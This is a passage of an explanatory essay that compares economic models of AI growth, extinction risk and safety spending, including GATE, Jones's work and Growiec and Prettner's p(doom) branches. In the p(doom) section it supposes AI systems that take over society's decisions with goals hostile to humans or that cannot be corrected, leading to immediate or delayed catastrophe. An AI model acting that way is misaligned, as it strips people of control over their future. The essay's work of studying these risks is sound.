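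The planner spends this much because AI that could do all human work would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and such AI would create value on that scale every year. Getting it even a few years sooner is worth giving up a great deal of consumption.

However, consumption falls by less than 24 percent of output. The world already saves about 27 percent of its output, and Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), explains that the planner moves a lot of money from ordinary capital into chips and data centres. In the simpler three-way problem, every dollar for capability comes out of consumption or safety.

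Potlogea and Ho consider the 23 percent growth figure extremely unlikely, and they tried three changes to make the model less extreme. The first lowers the returns to research, to reflect that companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how much AI can automate, with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks. Together, these two changes cut initial AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of output. The third stops workers from moving to tasks that AI cannot do yet. With all three changes, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, which is about the peak growth rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

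Actual investment is far below these levels. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected their capital investments that year to total $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is nearly three times what they spent in 2024, but only about 0.7 percent of the world output in GATE. GATE's planner would spend in about two weeks what big tech has spent on AI infrastructure to date, which is more than $1 trillion (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*).

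The comparison is rough because the four companies' figure includes some investment unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies, chip research and researchers' salaries. But even if the true total were three times as large, the planner would still spend more than ten times as much.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest several reasons why investors might hold back, including fear of future regulation or taxes, doubts about the cost of robots, and conformism, but they cannot identify the main one. Companies' inability to capture the full value of their research explains little, because adding it to the model barely changes the initial investment. GATE's planner can also redirect a quarter of the world economy in the first year, which makes it a poor guide to what real investors could do, so the gap may be due more to the model's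 assumptions than to investors' behavior.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI found that the model's results depend most on four inputs: the compute needed to automate every task, how far below that level automation starts to rise, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research.

The estimate that full automation needs 10^36.5 operations comes from a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on the human brain and on evolution. GATE's range is 10^33 to 10^41, so the highest value is a hundred million times the lowest.

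The returns to research are also uncertain, because the paper and Epoch AI's documentation give different values. These returns, equal to λ/φ, are the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research spending. The documentation lists 1.25 for software, but the paper sets λ to 0.14 and φ to 0.32, which gives 0.44. The difference matters because, according to the documentation, progress speeds up without limit if the returns stay above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

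### Limits and criticism

Some of GATE's simplifications make growth too fast. GATE assumes that AI needs no robots to do physical work, training data never runs out, and no law reserves a job for humans. Erdil and colleagues also cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. In the model, full automation takes a training run of about 10^30 operations, which is within that range, even when software reaches its assumed maximum of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency and models work as long as is useful on each problem.

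Other simplifications make growth too slow. The model holds technology outside AI fixed, so AI does not speed up science in general. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected that it effectively ignores superhuman performance. He also could not see how it accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research, and found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast. GATE is particularly unreliable after full automation, when the planner stops training new models because there are no human tasks left to automate.

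The economist Ben Golub gave a favourable review overall but thought the fixed relationship between human and AI labour was a significant weakness. AI that now helps experienced professionals by doing their routine work might later supervise or replace them, which could change the model's predictions about automation.

The results may also contain numerical errors, because the model is too complex to solve exactly and a computer instead searches for the best plan by repeatedly adjusting a trial one. Epoch AI later called its method "clunky" and said the optional additions can make the simulation especially unstable. Its researchers recommend using GATE for broad patterns rather than precise forecasts. The broad pattern here, that a planner who sees no danger in AI would invest far more than the world does now, held under the three changes that Potlogea and Ho tried.

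### Adding a chance of catastrophe

Golub also pointed out that AI companies ignore harms to others, including political instability and loss of control over weapons, as well as benefits, so slower development may be better for society. GATE's correction for research spillovers covers only the benefits. Potlogea and Ho accept that the harms count against their suggestion that the world invests too little.

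To include extinction, GATE would first need the constant ū. Without it, the sign of utility depends on the units: an ordinary income has positive utility measured in dollars and negative utility measured in millions of dollars. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in the American calibration above, the function becomes

u(c) = 8.22 − 2.22c^(−0.45),

with today's consumption set to 1. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 8.22.

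A modeller would also have to decide when the danger comes, since automation in GATE is gradual. Suppose it all comes at full automation, which society survives with probability q and which then makes consumption practically unlimited. Bringing that date forward by a year replaces a year with utility 6 by a year with expected utility 8.22q. The gain, before discounting, is

8.22q − 6.

If survival is certain, the gain is 2.22, worth about 2.2 years of today's consumption at the margin. A 10 percent risk of extinction lowers the gain to 1.4, so the planner should be willing to give up 37 percent less consumption to speed up full automation. At a 27 percent risk the gain is zero, and above that the planner should spend nothing on speeding it up. With γ = 2, the gain reached zero at a 14.3 percent risk, because utility had less room to rise. Both thresholds assume that safety research cannot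 reduce the risk.

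## How much extinction risk growth is worth: Jones's 2024 model

GATE's planner can spend money to speed up progress and never faces a catastrophe. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), by contrast, AI raises consumption but might kill everyone, and the planner decides only how much AI to use. Since there is no budget to divide, the problem is how much extinction risk a given amount of growth is worth.

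The 2023 working paper contains two models. In the simpler one, all the growth and danger arrive at once. The richer one follows growth, births and deaths over time.

### Running AI for T years

In the simple model, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as AI runs, and AI carries an extinction hazard of δ a year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies further by assuming that society picks T, faces the whole risk immediately and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption forever. Expected welfare per person is

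e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ.

Running AI a little longer costs δu(c), because everyone loses their utility with probability δ. It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner stops when the cost has caught up with the gain. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That value is 6 today and rises as people get richer, so the planner always stops eventually. The discount rate and the size of the population make no difference, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

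With CRRA utility and today's consumption set to 1, the planner stops at

c = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1))/ū]^(1/(γ−1)) when γ is above 1, or c = e^(g/δ − ū) when γ = 1.

For γ = 2, where ū is 7, this gives c = 11/7, or 1.57. At 10 percent growth, getting there takes 4.5 years.

### Forty years of AI, or none

Jones uses a deliberately generous figure for growth with AI, 10 percent a year, which is five times the long-run American rate. Jones says the annual extinction risks, 1 and 2 percent, are made up. The results below use the 1 percent risk.

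| γ | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the planner chooses a 4 percent risk and a 57 percent rise in consumption.

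At a hazard of 2 percent, none of the three planners runs AI at all, because g/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones fits all three utility functions to that same value of 6, so none of the planners starts AI if the hazard exceeds one-sixth of the growth rate, or 1.67 percent a year.

The two hazards in the paper lie on either side of that line, which makes the change look more sudden than it is. At 1.5 percent, the planner with log utility would run AI for about 7 years and accept a total risk of 9.5 percent. The time falls steeply as the hazard rises because v(c), the value of a year of life, grows slowly. Under log utility, a year of 10 percent growth adds only 0.1 to v(c), so raising it from 6 to 10 takes forty years. With γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, and the same increase requires much less growth.

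Log utility also has the odd consequence that the planner accepts more total risk when AI is safer. If the annual hazard is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner runs AI for 140 years and the total risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. It approaches 63 percent as the hazard approaches zero. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the annual hazard. Faster growth makes little difference in this case. At 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner runs AI for 5 years instead of 4.5 and takes a total risk of 4.8 percent.

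The stopping rule also sets a lower risk limit for richer people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, so 10 percent growth is worth an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is 0.8 percent. For this reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to accept the risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he also worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than most people.

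### The largest one-off risk worth taking

Suppose AI offers unlimited consumption at once, in return for a single risk of extinction. If society refuses, it stays at today's consumption and a flow utility of u(1). If it accepts and survives, flow utility rises to the ceiling, ū. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − risk) × ū exceeds u(1), so the largest acceptable risk is

1 − u(1)/ū.

This gives the earlier thresholds of 14.3 percent for γ = 2 and 27 percent for GATE's γ of 1.45. With γ = 3, the ceiling on utility is 6.5 and the threshold falls to 7.7 percent. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

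The limit also depends on the value of life. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, the limit at γ = 2 would be 1/13, also 7.7 percent.

### Growth that would happen anyway

The one-off limit overstates the case for AI because it assumes that consumption would stay constant forever without it. In the richer model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The planner chooses once whether to adopt AI or never have it, and adopting it brings a one-time risk of extinction.

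Welfare in this model adds up the utility of everyone alive, with births at a rate b and deaths at a rate m. Population growth is therefore b − m, and the effective discount rate is r = ρ − b + m, which Jones sets at 2 percent, half of it from a death rate of 1 percent a year. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, welfare is

ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)].

With γ = 2 and ordinary growth, that comes to 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 342, and unlimited consumption raises it to 350. The planner should therefore accept at most a 4.9 percent risk (1 − 325/342) for 10 percent growth, and 7.1 percent for unlimited consumption. The 7.1 percent is exactly half of 14.3 percent, because ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain anyway, after discounting. With γ = 3, ordinary growth would provide two-thirds of the gain, so the limit for unlimited consumption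 falls from 7.7 to 2.6 percent.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the cutoff for γ = 2 or 3 as "2% or less". The working paper supports that figure only for γ = 3.

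When γ is 2 or 3, it hardly matters whether AI brings 10 percent growth or infinite wealth. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online post that extends Jones's paper, adds 2 percent ordinary growth to the simple model and spreads the risk over the years AI runs. With near-log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, the planner never switches AI on.

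Ordinary growth reverses the simple model's answer for γ = 2 when AI growth is 10 percent, although Houlden considers its effect fairly modest overall, and it is modest when AI growth is 30 percent. If consumption would otherwise stay constant and the planner discounts at 2 percent, a year of AI at 10 percent growth adds about 5 units of welfare and risks 1 percent of 300, or 3 units. If consumption would have grown by 2 percent anyway, the year of AI adds only 2 units and risks 1 percent of 325, or 3.25 units. So the 4 percent risk that the planner accepts in Jones's first table depends on AI being the only source of growth.

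The model also assumes a fixed ceiling ū, which could lead it to understate how much AI risk is worth taking. Houlden reports Trammell's objection that the ceiling might rise over time, because new medicines, foods and devices let unlimited wealth buy a better life now than it could have a thousand years ago. If AI alone raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the risk worth taking for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7 to 19 percent.

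### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, average life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. The planner with γ = 2 then accepts a 29 percent risk instead of 4.9 percent, as the right-hand columns of the table show.

Extra consumption adds little because utility is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives give people more years at that utility, and the number of good years has no ceiling. In the formula, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of a constant flow of utility by a third. A 25 percent risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain, so the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 all lie a little above 25 percent. Even an AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent would justify a risk of about 26 percent at γ = 2.

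Jones explains this by saying that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Someone who faces a 1 percent yearly chance of dying from illness is better off if AI halves that chance but adds a 0.4 percent chance of extinction. This reasoning is sound for someone who cares only about their own survival. Someone who cares mainly that humanity continues would give the medical gain much less weight, because people dying at 100 instead of 200 does not threaten the species.

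The comparison also favors AI medicine, because Jones gives the society without AI ordinary economic growth but no medical progress, so its death rate stays at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after fifty years, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption and an immediate halving would fall from 30 to 21 percent at γ = 2. If ordinary medicine needed only twenty years, the acceptable risk would fall to 14 percent. Both figures are still far above the cutoffs without any medical benefit, so medical benefits still justify accepting much more risk, but how much more depends on how much sooner AI would deliver the cures.

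### Caring more about the future

A planner who discounts less has more to lose from extinction. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which leaves an effective discount rate of 0.55 percent. The extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for unlimited consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

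If AI also halves the death rate, the planner instead accepts an extinction risk of 91 percent at either value of γ. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate by another half a percentage point, to 0.05 percent. This makes welfare from a constant flow of utility eleven times as large, so the planner will accept a one-in-eleven chance of survival.

I find the 91 percent hard to take seriously. The calculation holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. At an effective discount rate of 0.05 percent, the planner gives substantial weight to people living 2,000 years from now. By then, the extra growth would have made the population about 22,000 times larger than it would otherwise have been.

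Jones anticipates the objection with another example, in which the same number of people are born every year and the planner does not discount at all. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population once, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. This supports the point that longer lives can justify large risks even for a planner who cares about the distant future. The other 41 percentage points come from assuming that the population grows forever.

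### Counting more people

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) replaces mortality with population growth. An AI that can double lifespans could presumably change birth rates too, harsimony argues, and AIs themselves might count as members of the population. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and makes consumption unlimited, the acceptable risk is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version with a halved death rate.

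The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth. Once the population grows as fast as the planner discounts, welfare is infinite, so the planner would accept any risk that left some chance of reaching it. Houlden finds the same effect in the simple model, where each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction hazard. If AI makes the population grow by 1 percent a year and carries a 1 percent hazard, the planner never switches it off. harsimony also warns that a society that kept gambling by such a rule would eventually be ruined.

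To make the planner more cautious, harsimony tries letting welfare rise with the logarithm of the population, which gives an acceptable risk of 36 percent. But this figure depends on setting today's population to 1. Shifting the utility function matters here for the same reason that ū does, although harsimony says it makes no difference. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so humanity at its present size has no more value than extinction. The logarithm of the actual population, about 8 billion, is 23. With 23 and a 3 percent discount rate, the faster population growth would raise welfare by less than 2 percent.

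A version that has even stronger risk aversion and uses the actual population gives 8 percent. Unlimited consumption justifies roughly that much by itself, as expected if extra people add almost nothing. So the range from 8 to 52 percent mostly reflects disagreement over a question in population ethics, whether a future with twice as many people is twice as good.

harsimony puts the median of various published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe at 25 percent, which all but the 8 percent version would accept.

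### Waiting for a safer AI

Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never having it, and leave out the option of waiting. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might reduce the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has come down. The cutoffs are enough to decide whether to adopt AI only when nobody can reduce the risk further.

Houlden adds the option of a pause to the simple model. AI brings 30 percent growth, ordinary growth is 2 percent, and the extinction risk starts at 1 percent a year. A six-month pause lowers that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden reports that the pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses value fairly slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the gain is 3.27 percent of all future welfare. In the cases where the pause lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4 percent.

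Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27 percent. A lower discount rate makes the best pause longer, because the planner loses less by postponing growth. The post originally concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either extra consumption lost its value slowly or the discount rate was low.

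That conclusion no longer stands as written, because in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause table. The program sometimes returned a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the table, which Houlden left unchanged.

A long pause can raise welfare, as the case of γ = 2 with a 2 percent discount rate shows. Without a pause, the planner runs AI for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2.4 percent, and welfare is 329. If the hazard falls by 10 percent a year, the best plan is to wait about fifteen years and then run AI for more than six years at a total risk of 1.4 percent. People end up richer and safer, though later, and welfare rises to 332. The gain is only about 1 percent, but even never using AI would lower welfare by just 2 percent from the best plan, or 7 units out of 332.

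In this extension the hazard falls simply because time passes. Houlden says that a real pause would have to come with investment in safety, which Jones modelled separately in 2025.

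## How much consumption to give up for safety: Jones, and Growiec and Prettner

*The AI Dilemma* examines how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever the planner does, so the planner doesn't choose capability spending and only divides output between consumption and safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner should tolerate and how much the planner would pay to eliminate it. "p(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe.

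### A formula for the safety budget

In Jones's model, a single risk of extinction comes at the end of a period of T years. Each person earns y, spends x on safety and consumes c = y − x. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as safety spending rises. People who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V, which the planner multiplies by a discount factor β. The planner maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

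As in the three-way problem, the last dollar must be worth the same in either use. Spent on safety, it adds −δ′(x)βV in expected future life (a gain, because δ′ is negative), so

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Now multiply both sides by x and divide by c × u′(c). The left side becomes x/c, which equals s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right side splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x)x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)].

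The first bracket is the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself. The last is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year.

For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by 0.01 percent, for example from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Then s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent, so the planner should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety. In slides from July 2025, Jones gets the same result with a risk one-tenth as large and spending ten times as effective. Both effectiveness figures are guesses.

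### What the money buys in Jones's model

Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, so the full model needs a function for the risk. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and Nx is the total spent by N people. The parameter α sets how effective the spending is. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction of the removable risk spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

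At the baseline, the risk without any safety spending, δ₀, is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each year's GDP spent halves the part that can still be removed. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, and spending two lowers it to 0.625 percent. The period lasts ten years, γ is 2 and the planner discounts by 1 percent a year. A 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the risk arrives. Together with discounting, this lowers the value of remaining life from 180 to about 122 years of consumption.

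Jones finds that the planner should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly safety spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
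| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Planner also values one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending can lower the optimal budget from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because the planner can remove most of the removable risk with less money.

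Every row except the last counts only people alive today. For the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which roughly triples what is at stake. Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments have good reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no special weight to the distant future.

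The first dollar spent on safety reduces the risk by only a limited amount, so the best safety budget is zero if that reduction is worth less than a dollar of consumption. In Jones's model, with the other parameters at their baseline values, this happens if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent.

Since nobody knows the right parameters, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 percent, the fraction that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

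| Simulation | Average best share | No spending | At least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| Same, valuing one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In fewer than 2 percent of the runs in the first row, the best budget is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP. It is nearly always either zero or large, and the 8.1 percent is an average of both kinds of result. That average is also not quite a recommendation, because each run finds the best budget for a planner who knows the parameters, whereas a real planner would have to choose one budget without knowing them.

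### Ten years of benefits for one year of costs

These shares are too high by Jones's own measure of what safety is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even eliminating the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

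The problem is a mismatch of units. The risk function includes ten years of safety spending, but in the calibration the planner pays for only one. If output over the ten-year period is set to 1, the value of remaining life should be 18, because it is worth 18 times a decade's consumption, but Jones uses 180.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's figures are roughly right for risks ten times as large. The planner should spend 15.8 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 10 percent, 8.3 percent if it is 5 percent, and nothing at the baseline risk of 1 percent. At the baseline, spending the whole first year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, or at a lower risk if the planner values future generations.

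The simulation results also change. By a rough estimate, the best level of spending would be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulations with risks up to 2 percent and in about half of those with risks up to 10 percent. The cautious figure of 1.8 percent becomes a total for the whole decade, or 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

The case for spending several percent of GDP depends on a larger risk than Jones's baseline. Many experts think the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. It is easier to defend Jones's weaker claim, quoted in Gilson (2026), that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". For the United States, 0.18 percent of GDP is about $56 billion a year. A New York Times article, reprinted as DT Next's *Future-proofing*, cites an estimate that the world spent a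 little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

### What Covid-19 shows about willingness to pay

Jones opens by comparing the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

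At the same price per unit of risk, a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify giving up 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. But the 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, and how much safety the lost output bought depends on how many would have died without them. People may also have been willing to pay more than 4 percent. Jones, Hall and Klenow estimated in 2020 that avoiding a pandemic with a 0.44 percent death rate would be worth 28 percent of GDP. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

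Covid and AI also differ in ways that matter for spending. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while what investing in AI safety would involve is less clear. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic got much of the benefit themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

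Chevalier prefers a comparison with asteroids. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority.

Chevalier's figure is better evidence of what governments will do than of what a planner should do. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, but also that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. A planner would have reason to respect that preference, but to correct for errors in judging probabilities.

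### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They arrange the possible futures as a series of branches:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁. Otherwise growth continues much as before.
- AI takes over the main decisions in society, with probability p₂. If it does not, slow human decisions hold growth back.
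- The AI that takes over has goals incompatible with human flourishing, with probability p₃. Humanity then dies out or permanently loses control of its future.
- If its goals are good at first, they cannot be corrected later, with probability p₄. This leads to a delayed catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the separate probabilities and make no forecast of their own.

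The main addition to Jones's models, in which the danger ends once humanity survives the arrival of AI, is delayed catastrophe. An AI might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, but cut off the supply only when a new technology makes that possible. Growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

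In the remaining branch, "cornucopia", AI takes over and its goals are good and stay good. Consumption then grows as fast as society accumulates chips and robots, and Growiec and Prettner consider 20 to 30 percent a year realistic. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year.

### How much risk the planner accepts

To find the largest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner compare discounted welfare with and without the takeover. Their preferred case has γ = 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth. In that case, the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner accepts AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If AI brings a 0.003 percent immediate risk and might also cause extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct its goals, the chance of that later extinction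 must be below 1.2 percent. If the extinction hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects AI.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with γ above 1, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless it was almost completely safe. Their limits on risk are far stricter than those in *The AI Dilemma*, mainly because their planner places a much higher value on life.

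Their utility function is (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero when c = 1. They define 1 as subsistence, the consumption below which people die, instead of choosing the constant ū to match what people pay for safety. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on this scale. That looks like an annual income in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. The next table shows the value of a year of life this implies, and recalculates the acceptable risk with a year of life worth the usual 6 years of consumption.

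| γ | Implied value of a year of life (years of consumption) | Acceptable immediate risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At γ = 1.5 and consumption of $40,000, a year of life is worth $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from American safety policy. At γ = 2, it is worth nearly $2 billion. With the usual value of a year of life, the planner still becomes more cautious as γ rises, but accepts risks of 8 to 16 percent for γ between 1.5 and 2, so "almost completely safe" is far too strong. Like Jones's cutoffs, these limits don't account for the option of waiting for a safer system.

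### How much the planner would pay

Assuming that nobody can stop AI, Growiec and Prettner ask what fraction of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to be certain of cornucopia. They calculate this only for log utility (γ = 1), because with higher values of γ the planner would give up almost everything.

With log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the AI future is worth as much as a constant flow of 20.8 units of utility a year. A 10 percent risk of immediate extinction reduces that by a tenth, or 2.08 units. Cutting consumption to a fraction f of its level lowers log utility by −log f, so people are indifferent between the cut and the risk when f = e^(−2.08), or 12.5 percent. They would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid the risk.

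| Danger removed | Most the planner would pay (share of consumption, every year) |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% risk of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
| 1% immediate risk plus a 1% risk after 50 years | 25% |

Giving up this much consumption is less painful than it sounds, because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year. Someone left with an eighth of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. The amount the planner would give up also depends less on the value of life than the risk limits do. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would still give up 80 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk.

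Growiec and Prettner use the 1 percent case to argue that even someone as optimistic as the AI researcher Yann LeCun should support heavy spending. They find that the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption at every growth and discount rate they tried. But LeCun puts the overall chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent, and their calculation starts after an AI takeover, when the chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent. At an immediate risk of 0.01 percent, the same method gives about 0.2 percent of consumption a year, which would still be a large increase on current spending.

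### A price for certainty and a budget for research

The 87.5 percent is the most consumption people would give up for guaranteed safety. It would be the right budget only if complete safety cost exactly that much. Growiec and Prettner do not model how spending reduces risk, so we cannot use their results to decide how much to spend on research with an uncertain payoff. If the spending only lowered the risk from 10 to 7.5 percent, people would give up at most about 40 percent of consumption, and they should give up less if a smaller amount would reduce the risk as much.

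In Jones's model, each additional dollar spent on safety removes less risk than the last, and half the risk remains however much people spend. The paper assumes a figure for risk reduction per dollar, although a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) wrote that a summary of the paper seems to lack one. In his slides, Jones lists the evidence on how effective such spending is among the open questions.

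### Could anyone spend that much usefully?

Raising safety spending from $100 million to even $100 billion a year would be a thousandfold increase. There are few experienced safety researchers and training more takes years, so large sums might be wasted if society had to spend them quickly.

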